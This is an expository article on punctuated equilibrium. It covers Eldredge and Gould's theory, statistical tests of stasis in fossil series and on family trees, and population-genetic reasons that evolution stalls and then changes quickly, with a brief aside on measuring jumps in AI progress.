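# Punctuated equilibrium as a model of innovation in evolution, human creativity and AI

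## The theory of punctuated equilibrium and its use as a model of innovation

Punctuated equilibrium is the theory in evolutionary biology that a species keeps much the same form for most of its existence, often for millions of years, and that most change happens in comparatively short episodes when one lineage splits into two. Palaeontologists call the long periods of little or no net change "stasis". The American palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the theory in 1972. People now also apply the term to policy-making, language, invention and the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), often without using the theory itself.

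### What Eldredge and Gould proposed

In *Punctuated Equilibria*, Eldredge and Gould argued against a strict form of gradualism. Gradualism in general is the view that change accumulates in many small steps over time, at a steady or varying rate. "Phyletic gradualism", the form they attributed to their fellow paleontologists, holds that an entire ancestral population, across all or most of its range, turns slowly and evenly into a new species. On that view, an ideal fossil record would be an unbroken series of intermediates, and any break means that part of the record is missing. Darwin made this argument in 1859, when he explained the scarcity of intermediates by the extreme imperfection of the geological record.

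Eldredge and Gould objected that this explanation could fit any finding. Gradualists could treat a smooth fossil series as evidence for their view and attribute the breaks in any other series to missing rock. Eldredge and Gould cited a 1970 study of fossil snails, which concluded that a pause in sedimentation had probably caused an apparent jump in form, though it offered no geological evidence for or against such a pause.

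Eldredge and Gould took their alternative from the study of living animals. The biologist Ernst Mayr had proposed that new species form when a small population becomes cut off at the edge of its parent species' range. *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s* (Dresow, 2025) explains that such a population is a good candidate for rapid change because it is small and probably lives in unfamiliar conditions, and that it eventually becomes unable to interbreed with the parent population. Mayr also thought that the genes of an established species are so interdependent that natural selection cannot easily change them until a fall in numbers weakens that interdependence. Biologists call the formation of species in geographic isolation "allopatric speciation". In *Reflections on punctuated equilibria*, Eldredge (2024) acknowledges that he and Gould took this theory and applied it to fossils, and he describes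 punctuated equilibrium as allopatric speciation plus stasis.

If new species form by Mayr's process, the parent species at any one site should persist through many layers of rock, fluctuating in form but showing no overall trend. The new species forms elsewhere, in a small area and among few individuals, so collectors will rarely find fossils from the transition. If the new species later spreads into the parent's territory, it appears at the site already distinct, and the layers there show a sharp break. This break accurately records the new species' arrival, which is why Eldredge and Gould could write that "many breaks in the fossil record are real".

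The stability of species before and after a break in the fossil record is also evidence, and it is harder to explain away than the break itself, because missing rock can hide intermediate forms but can't make a changing species look constant. Eldredge and Gould pointed out that if most species were changing steadily, even widely spaced samples should differ from one to the next, from older to younger rock. According to Eldredge, a species shows plenty of variation within populations and between regions, but individuals from near the end of its history tend to look very much like the earliest ones.

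Eldredge's own example was *Phacops rana*, a trilobite (an extinct sea-dwelling arthropod) of the Middle Devonian, nearly 390 million years ago. The lenses of its eyes sit in vertical rows, or files, and the number of files is constant within almost every population. The oldest North American specimens have 18. In the shallow seas that then covered the continent's interior, animals with 18 files persist through a long stretch of rock, animals with 17 abruptly replace them, and animals with 15 later replace those. The change from 18 to 17 apparently took place in a sea on the continent's eastern margin, while the 18-file form continued unaltered in the interior. Eldredge had a sample from that sea, found in central New York, in which some animals have 18 full files, some have a partly reduced first file, and a few lack that file. All the younger specimens from the region have 17, until the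 next reduction. The 17-file form moved into the interior only after the seas there withdrew and the older animals died out. The interior rock alone would therefore suggest a slow reduction with the intermediate rock missing. A second mixed sample, also from New York, marks the change to 15. Both mixed samples cover a short span of rock and a small area.

Gould's example was a Bermudan land snail, *Poecilozonites bermudensis*, over the last 300,000 years. An eastern and a western stock lived in parallel for most of that time, and their shells fluctuated together with the climate without drifting apart. Gould concluded that four times, a local population had split off whose adults kept the shell features of juveniles. He estimated that one of these offshoots ended up with a range no more than 200 metres across. The offshoots could easily have been mistaken for stages of gradual change, and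 Gould needed geography as well as shell shape to argue that each had arisen separately. One measurement of the shell's opening rises steadily when the three eastern offshoots are plotted in order of age. On another measurement, two of the three varied over their own histories in the opposite direction to the supposed trend.

Eldredge and Gould's two examples were thin evidence for a general law of evolution, and they more or less said so. Both examples came from their own work, and in both they thought the diverging groups had probably not reached full genetic isolation, which would make them subspecies rather than species. They conceded that there was little hard evidence for either punctuated equilibrium or gradualism, and that preconceptions coloured their own readings as much as their opponents'. Proper statistical tests came later, but the 1972 paper turned stasis from an embarrassment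 into something that needed explaining.

### How fast is "sudden"?

A change that geologists call sudden is slow by any other standard. Gould told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that a species may take thousands of years to branch off, which is a tiny fraction of one per cent of the stable period that follows. Suppose, for illustration, that a species takes 5,000 years to form and then lasts 5 million. In a cliff where 50 metres of evenly laid sediment cover the whole history, the change fills about 5 centimetres. If the animal breeds once a year, those 5 centimetres span 5,000 generations. Its body length could double in that time with an average increase of only about 0.014 per cent per generation, far too little to notice by comparing parents with offspring.

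The theory therefore does not require saltation, meaning a large change in a single step. Some critics have treated it as a version of the best-known saltationist idea, the "hopeful monster", an organism with an extreme mutation that founds a new lineage. The confusion comes partly from the word "gradual", which can describe either the mode of change or its tempo. The web essay *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* distinguishes these two senses and quotes Mayr on the need to keep gradualness and rate apart. A population can change in tiny increments and still undergo nearly all of its change in a thousandth of its history, and punctuated equilibrium is a claim about this uneven timing. It concerns how the formation of single species looks at the scale of geological time. Dresow finds that the popular press still mistakes it for a theory about great bursts of diversity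 such as the Cambrian explosion.

### A theory and a pattern

*Approaches to Macroevolution* (Jablonski, 2017) classifies evolutionary change by whether it is continuous or comes in bursts, and by whether it occurs when lineages branch or within a lineage that never branches. Punctuated equilibrium, as Eldredge and Gould proposed it, combines bursts with branching, so a burst alone is not enough. Phyletic gradualism is continuous change without branching. Fossils provide examples of all four combinations. Jablonski complains that "punctuated equilibrium" has become a blanket label for any sudden change in any system, "from biology to linguistics to education policy", and wants the term restored to its original use for species over geological time.

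In *The many ways toward punctuated evolution* (2024), Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues, including Eldredge, recommend "punctuated evolution" for the step-like pattern in general, whatever its cause and whatever is evolving, so that "punctuated equilibria" can go back to naming the theory. They worry that people who borrow the theory as a metaphor will repeat the old quarrels. On this usage, a machine that hardly improves for decades and then improves quickly may be a case of punctuated evolution, but it is not a case of punctuated equilibrium, because no species has split.

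### Four shapes of progress

Whether progress comes in steps is less obvious than it sounds, and it has to be established before asking why. The table shows four simple shapes of progress, using invented yearly scores. The fourth shape takes up six rows, five for tasks that each jump once and one for their average.

| Shape | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
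| Linear (adds the same amount) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Exponential (multiplies by the same amount) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Step-like | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Step-like in detail: task A | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Task B | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Task C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Task D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Task E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Smooth in aggregate: average of A to E | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

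The average climbs as evenly as the linear series, although no single task improves gradually. This happens only because the jumps fall in different years. If all five tasks had jumped in year 4, the average would have jumped too. Eldredge and Gould similarly accepted that some groups of species show long trends in one direction. They suggested that each species stays the same, while those that happen to differ in a favourable direction survive more often. Someone looking back could draw a straight line through the result. In the interview, Gould compared this pattern to a staircase, in contrast to a ball that someone pushes steadily up a slope.

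The same change can look sudden or gradual depending on how often it is measured. In the step-like row, the score goes from 10 to 40 between two yearly readings, but monthly readings might have shown a steady climb of 10, 12.5, 15 and so on up to 40. More frequent readings can also reveal jumps in a curve that looks smooth. If each task's jump took a single day, daily readings of the smooth average would be flat except for five jumps of 10 points. With 500 such tasks jumping on different days, each jump would move the average by only a tenth of a point and would be hard to notice.

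The vertical scale matters as much. On an ordinary chart the exponential row looks nearly flat at first and then seems to rise suddenly. The first four values lie in the bottom quarter, and the last year brings more than half of the total rise. The suddenness is an illusion, because a chart that stopped in year 4 would look the same, with the last year again contributing more than half. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the row becomes a straight line. The linear row doubles in its first year but gains only 20 per cent in its last, so on a logarithmic chart its steady progress looks like an early burst that fades. A real step can remain visible on both scales, as the one from 10 to 40 does (two doublings in one year, none in the others). But the same 30 points added to a score of 1,000 would be a 3 per cent rise, which would be barely visible on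 a logarithmic chart. A claim that progress was "sudden" is therefore too vague to check unless it names the measure, the time unit and the scale.

Claims about jumps require more care in AI than in most fields, because a jump can be measured in several ways. The behaviour of a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time, over many repetitions, until the program makes fewer errors. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A jump can refer to a change in one network's score during training, in the scores of larger and larger networks, or in the best score anyone has reached so far, year by year. The horizontal axis is the amount of training in the first case, network size in the second and calendar time in the third, so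 a jump on one need not appear on the others.

### What a borrower can claim

People who carry the theory over to innovation may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to the next.

The most modest claim is that innovation follows a pattern similar to punctuated equilibrium, with long stasis and then rapid change. A well-chosen time series can settle whether it does. By this standard, punctuated evolution is widespread. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues list reported cases in tumours, viruses, birdsong, languages and early states.

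Showing that two systems change for similar reasons takes much more evidence than showing that they change in a similar pattern. A full counterpart of the 1972 theory would need something like a small group cut off from the mainstream, a parent form that carries on unchanged, and a later spread into the parent's territory. A looser version would need only the same kind of obstacle to change and the same kind of event to remove it. Even the looser version looks doubtful as a general rule, since the causes that Duran-Nebreda and colleagues list vary so much. In their account, viruses are held back by a design that no small change can improve until the right mutations occur, while early states are held back by technological barriers until rivalry with other states breaks them. They do hope that such different systems share dynamics which the same mathematics could describe. But even within biology,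 the pattern can be accepted without the proposed cause. The Why Evolution Is True blog post *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021) allows that the fossil pattern may be right but calls the processes that Eldredge and Gould proposed for it "definitively falsified". Outside biology, people often name no cause at all. Bryson, in *Puncturing what?* (2025), describes a class on technological competition in which the lecturer illustrated punctuated equilibria with a growth curve that had a few steep phases. Bryson wondered what was supposed to be growing, for whom, and what breaks the equilibrium.

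Punctuated equilibrium offers very little help in predicting the next jump, though this is the most ambitious claim made for it. Eldredge and Gould could say where a new species was likely to form and what its arrival would look like in rock, but they treated the invasion of new environments as a matter of chance and gave no way to predict when it would happen. The statistical models that biologists fit to punctuated fossil series typically insert a shift where the data already contain one, which Duran-Nebreda and colleagues describe as closer to an after-the-fact fit than a prediction. The theory therefore doesn't support the argument that a field must be due for a breakthrough because it has been stuck for years. Such a forecast would need separate evidence about how long the waits usually last, or some measurable sign that comes before the jump.

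## Testing whether species change in bursts

Palaeontologists disagreed about stasis for some thirty years, partly because they judged it by eye. Looking at the same measurements, one person could see a species staying the same and another could see slow change with random variation on top. The American palaeontologist Gene Hunt noted in slides for a Paleontological Society short course that some major reviews of the fossil evidence had concluded that stasis dominates, and others that gradualism does. In *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (2006), Hunt proposed turning each claim into an equation and seeing which one fits the measurements best.

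### Four models of a fossil series

To build a fossil series, a researcher takes specimens from a stack of rock layers of known age. For each layer, they measure one trait, such as shell width, on as many specimens as possible and record the average and its margin of error. Researchers then compare four models of how the trait changed over time. In a random walk, each step is as likely to go up as down, regardless of earlier steps, so the trait has no direction but can still end up far from where it began. Directional change is a random walk whose average step is not zero. In stasis, the trait fluctuates around a fixed value. A multi-stage model applies different rules to different parts of the series, for example stasis, then a jump, then stasis around a new value.

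Duran-Nebreda and colleagues use one equation, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, as a common framework:

dz(t) = α(θ − z(t)) dt + σ dW(t)

Here z(t) is the average value of the trait at time t, and dz(t) is its change over a very short interval, dt. The optimum, θ, is the value that natural selection favours, and α is the strength of selection towards it. In the last term, dW(t) is a random number with mean zero and variance dt, and σ sets the size of the random changes. Selection therefore pulls the trait towards the optimum more strongly the further away it is, while the random changes move it up or down.

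Setting α to zero removes the pull and leaves a pure random walk. When α is above zero, a trait that starts near θ shows stasis. Directional change has no optimum, and a constant drift μ replaces the pull: dz(t) = μ dt + σ dW(t). To get a jump, the modeller switches the optimum from θ₁ to θ₂ partway through.

Suppose time is measured in thousands of years and σ is 1. A random walk will typically be about 10 units from its starting point after 100,000 years and 20 units after 400,000. But if α is 0.1, the trait typically stays within about 2.2 units of its optimum, however long the series runs. The same pull closes half of any gap between the trait and its optimum in about 7,000 years. Most fossil series are too coarse to show that change, so a population moving smoothly to a new optimum would look as if it had jumped.

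### Choosing between the models

A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the actual measurements. Under directional change, for example, the difference between the averages of two samples T steps apart should be close to T times the average step. The variance of that difference should be T times the variance of a single step, plus the sampling error of the two averages. A computer searches for the average step and step variance that make the whole series most probable.

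Likelihood alone would favour complicated models, because an extra adjustable parameter can only improve the fit. Researchers therefore usually compare models by the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where L is the likelihood and k is the number of parameters. A lower score is better, and short series need a further correction. Directional change has one more parameter than a random walk, the bias. If adding the bias raises ln L by 0.8, the AIC gets worse by 0.4 and the random walk has the better score. If it raises ln L by 3, the AIC improves by 4 and directional change has the better score. Researchers often convert the scores into "Akaike weights", which express the relative support for each model and add up to 1. With only two models, a difference of 4 gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12.

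Adding a jump must also improve the fit enough to justify two more adjustable quantities, the jump's position and the new average. Sometimes it does, as in an example from Duran-Nebreda and colleagues, the trilobite *Flexicalymene*. A single jump at the ninth sample fits the number of rings in its tail better than any one rule for the whole series does.

In *Evolutionary Transition in the Late Neogene Planktonic Foraminiferal Genus Truncorotalia*, Bicknell, Collins and colleagues (2018) measured 1,459 shells of a single-celled marine organism from a seabed core covering 5.9 to 4.5 million years ago. An earlier study had described the change in this lineage as gradual. Of the nine models they compared, the best for the main measure of shape was a random walk that gave way to stasis about 5.1 million years ago, with a weight of 0.916. Gradual directional change had a weight of 0.012. For a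 second measure of the same shells, the best model was stasis with a jump, but its weight was only 0.512, and a plain random walk had 0.127. Which model fits best therefore depends partly on the trait measured.

This jump is good evidence for a burst but poor evidence for punctuated equilibrium. Bicknell and colleagues found no sign of two forms living side by side, so they could not show that the lineage had split. The jump also falls exactly where their material switches from one drill hole to another, less than 10 metres away, and just after an interval with no normal specimens. They think a migrating population is an unlikely cause of the jump, but they could not rule it out.

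### What the surveys found

Single cases like this don't show what is usual. In 2007 Hunt fitted three models (directional change, random walk and stasis) to 251 series from 53 lineages. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues report that only about 5 per cent of the series favoured directional change, and that the rest divided about evenly between stasis and random walks. This counted against phyletic gradualism, particularly as palaeontologists had probably been keener to publish trends than stasis.

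The sample was uneven, though. According to Hunt's slides for the Paleontological Society, more than half of the series came from microfossils, and each series had between 6 and 114 samples. On average, sampling error accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in a series. Some of Hunt's random walks could be slow trends, because a weak trend is hard to detect in a short series. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a study of human evolution, explains that a small but persistent bias looks like noise until it has had a long time to accumulate. If the bias per step is a tenth of the typical random step, it takes 100 steps for the accumulated bias to equal the accumulated randomness.

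It is also unclear whether random walks count as stasis. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues argue that they may, because populations in different regions wander in different directions and the species as a whole doesn't change. This may well be right for widespread species, but few studies have followed one species in several regions. Nothing holds a single population on a random walk to its old form, and some unbranched lineages did end up quite different from their original form.

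*Simple versus complex models of trait evolution* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015), a later and larger comparison, covered 709 series and also tested more complicated models. Stasis throughout best described 38 per cent of the series, and directional change throughout best described 9 per cent. Random walks or mixed models best described the other 53 per cent. Including series that showed each pattern for at least part of their span raises the figure for stasis to 63 per cent, but the figure for directional change to only 13 per cent. Kjetil Voje's 2016 survey of 450 series, many of which were also in the 2015 comparison, gave 34 per cent for stasis and 12 per cent for directional change.

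Stasis is several times as common as steady change, but it is the majority pattern only if the mixed cases are counted as stasis. It is also less common in longer series, as we would expect if species eventually change.

Hunt and colleagues then simulated traits that adapted to a long record of past temperatures. The simulations reproduced important features of the fossil data, including how common stasis is. Stasis in the fossil record is therefore compatible with a population that kept adapting as conditions fluctuated.

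### Looking for bursts on family trees

Most fossil series follow one unbranched lineage, so they can test for stasis but provide little evidence for or against the other half of the theory, that change comes mainly when lineages split. The second method uses a family tree of many species. Suppose two living species share an ancestor from 50 million years ago, and the line to one passed through three splits while the line to the other passed through ten. Both lines have had the same time for gradual change, so if each split adds extra change, the second line should have changed more.

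Mark Pagel, Chris Venditti and Andrew Meade applied this test to DNA in a 2006 paper, *Large punctuational contribution of speciation to evolutionary divergence at the molecular level*. For each path from the root of a tree to a living species, they compared the total genetic change with the number of splits. They attributed about 22 per cent of the DNA changes to splits and the rest to gradual divergence. They found the effect more than twice as often in plants and fungi as in animals.

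This test treats the tree as correct, although the software that built it may have assumed gradual change. The test also counts only the splits on the tree, so it misses those where one branch led only to extinct species that nobody has found.

Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, tried to fix both problems by estimating the tree, the gradual change and the bursts together. They write the change along each branch as

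change = μ × τ × r + s

where μ is the average rate of gradual change for the whole tree, τ is the branch's duration, r is the branch's own rate relative to that average, and s is the "spike", the abrupt change at the split. Suppose the gradual rate is 0.5 per cent of DNA positions per million years and the spike is 2 per cent. A branch of 10 million years then changes by 7 per cent, and a branch of 1 million years by 2.5 per cent. Without spikes, the short branch would have a tenth of the long branch's change. With them, it has more than a third, and this excess on short branches is the signal that the method looks for.

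To allow for missing species, Douglas and colleagues also estimate the number of hidden splits, or "stubs", on each branch. Each stub adds another burst to that branch's spike. The researchers calculate the expected number of stubs from their estimates of how often lineages split and die out. Older branches tend to have more stubs.

A switch in the model turns the spikes on or off, and the analysis estimates the probability of each setting. Douglas and colleagues accept an answer only when the evidence favours it by at least ten to one. They tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the correct model, and it never chose the wrong one in these trials. With 500 DNA positions, it identified the correct model in 150 of 200 cases and was undecided in the other 50. With 20 positions, it was right in only 13 of 200 and undecided in the rest.

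On real data the answers varied a great deal.

| Data | Support for spikes | Share of change at splits |
|---|---|---|
| Cephalopods (79 living and fossil forms, 153 body traits) | Overwhelming | 99% |
| An enzyme family (142 proteins) | Overwhelming | 27% |
| 11 standard gene datasets | 5 for, 3 against, 3 uncertain | 9% to 66% in the five that favoured spikes |

A fourth analysis, of Indo-European languages, put the share at 24 per cent. For cephalopods, the group that includes squid, octopuses and nautiluses, Douglas and colleagues estimate that gradual change altered fewer than 2 of the 153 traits in 500 million years, while an average split altered about 7.

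The paper leaves doubt about whether the idea applies generally, because three of the eleven gene datasets gave evidence against the spikes and three more were inconclusive. A researcher quoted in a Royal Society Te Apārangi news item, *Octopus, squid study yields new evidence on evolution*, overstates this result by saying that the paper "removes all doubt" on the question. The enzymes, which attach amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) to the molecules that carry them, are also weak evidence about species. Many of the splits in their tree are between copies of a gene rather than populations of animals, and their main families separated before the last common ancestor of all living things.

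The 99 per cent figure is also open to some doubt. Douglas and colleagues inferred about 111 hidden splits among the cephalopods, more than the number of forms in the dataset, which means that much of the branching that supposedly caused the changes is itself an estimate. They acknowledge that their method wrongly assigned a large amount of abrupt change to the nautilus lineage, although the living nautilus has the same recorded traits as its fossil ancestor near the base of the tree. They also point out that traits may change together. An animal that loses its shell loses every trait that describes the shell, and the method counts each loss as a separate change.

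A more basic limit is that comparing traits at the two ends of a branch shows how much changed along it but not when. A burst in the middle of a branch, far from any split, would produce the same total change as a burst at the start. The main comparison was between a model of gradual change and one that added bursts at splits, and it included no model with bursts at other times. The results are strong evidence that change on some trees is not proportional to time, but weaker evidence that splitting is the reason.

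### Can small steps explain the large changes?

Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022), in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of the 2006 study's, although two of them had worked on that study. They modeled the body sizes of 2,859 mammal species, starting with a random walk along the family tree. They then added two kinds of change wherever these improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity: a directional shift in size along a branch, and a change in how widely the descendants of a branching point went on to vary.

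Fitting the mammal data took 417 directional shifts and 119 changes in variability. The shifts were large, averaging more than fivefold. The biggest increase was nearly a hundredfold, over 7.6 million years, on the branch leading to a group of baleen whales. Pagel and colleagues argue that biased random walks can produce even changes this large, and that jumps therefore need no special mechanism.

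The arithmetic supports the mammal study's argument against exotic mechanisms. If a generation took ten years, a hundredfold increase over that whole branch would need average growth of only about 0.0006 per cent per generation. If the whales instead did all their growing in the first 100,000 years, their growth during that time would still average less than 0.05 per cent per generation. Both histories consist of small steps, but only the second is punctuated. Eldredge and Gould never required large single steps, so the study leaves open when change happened within each branch, and data on living species can't easily settle that.

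### Gaps, noise and small samples

Fossils could in principle show whether species change in bursts, but the evidence depends on how accurately the fossils are dated. Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, cite estimates that rock sections preserve only 3 to 30 per cent of the time they span. They simulated the growth of two tropical limestone platforms under changing sea levels, let artificial species evolve while the rock formed, and then sampled the fossils as if sediment had built up steadily.

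Gradual directional change often looked punctuated, because a long gap in the rock makes it appear as a sudden step. Stasis still looked like stasis. The length of the longest gap mattered more than the total amount of missing time, so a section with many short, regular gaps may be a better record than a more complete one with a single long gap. The distortion was clearest by eye, while where on the platform the samples came from made only a small difference to which model the statistical tests favoured.

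The dates assigned to fossils can affect whether a lineage appears to have evolved in a burst, as in the plankton *Globorotalia*. In the 1980s a team reported that this lineage had evolved unusually fast for about 600,000 years and proposed "punctuated gradualism" as a common pattern. As Hohmann and colleagues recount, Norman MacLeod later found that the fast interval coincided with a period when sediment built up slowly, so more change was recorded in less rock. With corrected dates, the burst disappeared. Yet Hunt (2008), in *Gradual or pulsed evolution*, compared explicit models for *Globorotalia* and found most support for two periods of stasis separated by a period of faster, undirected change.

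These results mostly support Eldredge and Gould's argument that missing rock cannot create a false appearance of stasis. But too few specimens can, and Hohmann and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Bjarte Hannisdal in which small samples made evolution look like stasis whatever the true pattern was. Hunt's method allows for sampling error, but when that error is nearly half of the variation, not much is left to distinguish the models.

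Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found a related fault in the model for directional change. Ergon simulated 1,000 series with a known trend, ten samples each and realistic measurement error. In 397 of them, the best estimate of the step variance (how much individual steps differ from one another) was an impossible negative value. With irregularly spaced samples, the number rose to 439. The researcher then has to set the variance to zero, which turns the biased random walk into a steady trend plus measurement noise. The estimated slope could be up to 50 per cent steeper or shallower than the estimate from generalised least squares, a standard regression method that Ergon recommends instead.

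This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how fast a particular species changed, but it is less serious for the surveys. Ergon's average slope was almost exactly right, so the simulations give little reason to think that Hunt missed many strong trends. Some of the few trends in the surveys could even be accidents, because when Ergon made the random steps much larger, two runs with identical settings produced convincing trends in opposite directions.

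### Naming species by their shape

Critics have long suspected that the link between change and splitting is circular. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues note that researchers can identify extinct species only by their form. If a lineage changes quickly without splitting, a palaeontologist may well give the later fossils a new species name, so the change will coincide with the "origin of a species" by definition. Conversely, two populations may split without any visible difference, and their fossils will then appear to show only stasis.

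The best way to show that a lineage split is to find the ancestor still alive after its descendant appears, because two forms that exist at the same time must be separate lineages. The two founding examples of punctuated equilibrium were Eldredge's trilobites and Gould's Bermudan snails. The trilobites pass this test, at least on Eldredge's reading. But in 2019 Paul Hearty and Storrs Olson published more accurate dates for the snails and found that the supposed ancestors did not survive alongside their descendants. They still saw stasis and rapid change, but in lineages that had not split, so the snails no longer seem to be an example of punctuated equilibrium, which ties rapid change to splitting.

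The textbook case has also become less certain. From the 1980s Alan Cheetham and colleagues studied *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of bryozoans (tiny colonial sea animals), and found small fluctuations within species and much larger differences between them. According to the University of Oslo, a newer study led by Voje found that the bursts of change when species split depended on how the earlier work had handled missing data and combined different types of trait. Defenders of the theory answer that the species still overlap in time with their relatives and mostly end with a form close to the one they began with, and that punctuated equilibrium requires no more than this.

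Their answer shows that the theory is ambiguous. "Change happens at splits" can mean that evolution speeds up when a lineage divides, which Douglas and colleagues tried to measure. It can also mean that most lasting new forms begin as branches rather than as later stages of an old species, even if the branch changes no faster than usual. The second claim is easier to satisfy, and evidence for it does not support the first.

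### How much change comes with splitting?

Sustained directional change is rare, and this is about as well established as anything in the field. The result holds in every large survey and under different sets of models, and the known faults of the fossil record do not seem big enough to overturn it. Stasis is clearly common. Jablonski adds that rates of change mostly lie between those of a random walk and stasis, and closer to stasis.

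People still disagree about how to describe these results. *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023* counts both the 2015 and the 2016 surveys as further support for the theory, although in each of them stasis throughout was the best model for fewer than four in ten series. Those numbers are too low to say that stasis dominates, but it would be fair to say that stasis is the most distinctive thing fossils show about species.

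The share of change that comes with splitting is much less certain. Stanley (2025), in *Why the punctuational model of evolution is valid*, defends the view that most evolution takes place during branching. There is too little direct fossil evidence to confirm or refute this. A test requires detailed fossil series for many related species, joined into one family tree, so that researchers can compare change within species with change between them. Hunt did this in 2013 for *Poseidonamicus*, a genus of small deep-sea crustaceans, using 51 populations from 14 lineages. Nearly all of the change in one measure of shape came at splits. The best estimates were almost none for another measure of shape and about half for body size, but the margins of error for both ran from nearly zero to nearly 100 per cent.

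## Why evolving populations stall and then change quickly

Stasis needs explaining because living populations can change quickly. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues note that traits often evolve quickly over short periods but stay within limits over long ones. Biologists have proposed several mechanisms that could produce both long stasis and rapid change. Most can operate within a single population, so they may explain punctuated evolution whether or not lineages split.

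### Waiting for a rare mutation

The simplest reason a population stalls is that useful mutations are rare. An example is a population of N bacteria in an unchanging environment, where almost every mutation is harmful or makes no difference. Beneficial mutations arise at a rate of ν per cell per generation, and each gives its carrier a reproductive advantage s, where s = 0.1 means 10 per cent.

The population produces Nν beneficial mutants per generation, but most of them leave no lasting descendants. Each begins as a single cell, which may die by accident before it has divided many times. According to Barrick, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Genome evolution and adaptation in a long-term experiment with Escherichia coli*, the chance of surviving this stage is about 2s when s is small. The average wait for a successful mutant is therefore

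wait = 1 / (2sNν)

In a population of one million bacteria, a beneficial mutation with a rate of one in a billion appears about once in 1,000 generations. With a 10 per cent advantage, only one in five of these mutants survives, so the wait for a surviving one is about 5,000 generations.

Once the mutant has enough descendants to be safe from accidents, chance matters much less. Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2020), in *Punctuated equilibrium as the default mode of evolution of large populations*, describe the spread with the logistic equation

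dx/dt = s x (1 − x)

where x is the mutants' share of the population. Under this equation, the ratio of mutants to non-mutants grows by a factor of e^s each generation. It starts near 1/N, when there is one mutant, and ends near N, when one non-mutant is left. It therefore has to grow by a factor of N², which takes

spread = 2 ln(N) / s

or about 280 generations in this example. The visible part is shorter still, because the mutants go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 90 generations.

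This pattern depends heavily on the size of the population. The table keeps the same mutation rate and advantage and changes only N.

| Bacteria | Average wait (generations) | Time to spread (generations) | Wait divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 230 | 220 |
| 1 million | 5,000 | 280 | 18 |
| 10 million | 500 | 320 | 1.6 |
| 100 million | 50 | 370 | 0.14 |

The size of the advantage does not affect the last column, because s appears in both formulas and cancels out. The number of beneficial mutations per generation determines whether evolution looks step-like. In the largest population, new mutants appear while earlier ones are still spreading, so there are no clear pauses. If the bacteria cannot exchange genes, the mutant lineages also compete, and one with a good mutation may die out because another has a better one. Biologists call this clonal interference. The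 two formulas do not describe such a population well, because they assume one successful mutation at a time.

### Stuck on a local peak

A population can stall because no single mutation would make its members fitter. In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, a map that gives every possible genotype (an organism's genetic make-up) a height equal to its fitness (its expected reproductive success). Genotypes that differ by one mutation are neighbours on the map. Selection moves a population uphill until it reaches a local peak, a genotype fitter than all its neighbours. There may be a higher peak elsewhere, but to reach it the population would have to cross a valley of less fit genotypes.

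*Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) showed that a population can get across a valley of lower fitness without all of its members crossing it. Most individuals stay on the peak and keep producing less fit mutants, whose families soon die out. The wait ends when one of these families happens to acquire the remaining mutations in time. In the paper's model, the wait grows roughly exponentially with the valley's width (the number of mutations needed) but much more slowly with its depth. The paper therefore found it misleading to compare evolution to a particle escaping over an energy barrier, where the escape time depends mainly on the barrier's height.

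Suppose a population of one million bacteria needs two particular mutations in a fixed order, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at any division. If the first mutation alone is fatal, both must occur in the same division, and the average wait is about a trillion generations. If the first mutation only reduces reproduction by 10 per cent, each family of mutants produces an average of ten cells before dying out, and the wait falls to about 100 billion generations. Making the valley much shallower shortens the wait tenfold, whereas requiring a third mutation would lengthen it by a factor of at least 100 million.

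A population can leave a peak in two other ways. The environment may change so that the old peak is no longer a peak. Or genetic drift, the random change caused by chance differences in who reproduces, may carry a small population into a shallow valley despite the slight disadvantage. Drift would give small, isolated populations, like those in Mayr's theory of speciation, an advantage in finding new designs. However, Bakhtin and colleagues cite several lines of evidence that novelty often arises in large populations, which have more mutations.

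### Searching a neutral network

A population that can't move uphill on a fitness landscape can still move sideways, though a drawing of the landscape makes it look stuck. Real genotypes can mutate at many positions, and many of those mutations leave fitness unchanged. Genotypes of equal fitness therefore form large connected sets, called neutral networks, and a population can move through one of these mutation by mutation. Its genes keep changing while its form and fitness stay the same. The stall ends when an individual reaches a genotype that is one mutation away from a fitter one, and that mutation then occurs.

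In van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's analysis, a population finds such an exit orders of magnitude faster than it crosses a valley. They conclude that a population that appears stuck will most probably escape along a neutral path, if one exists.

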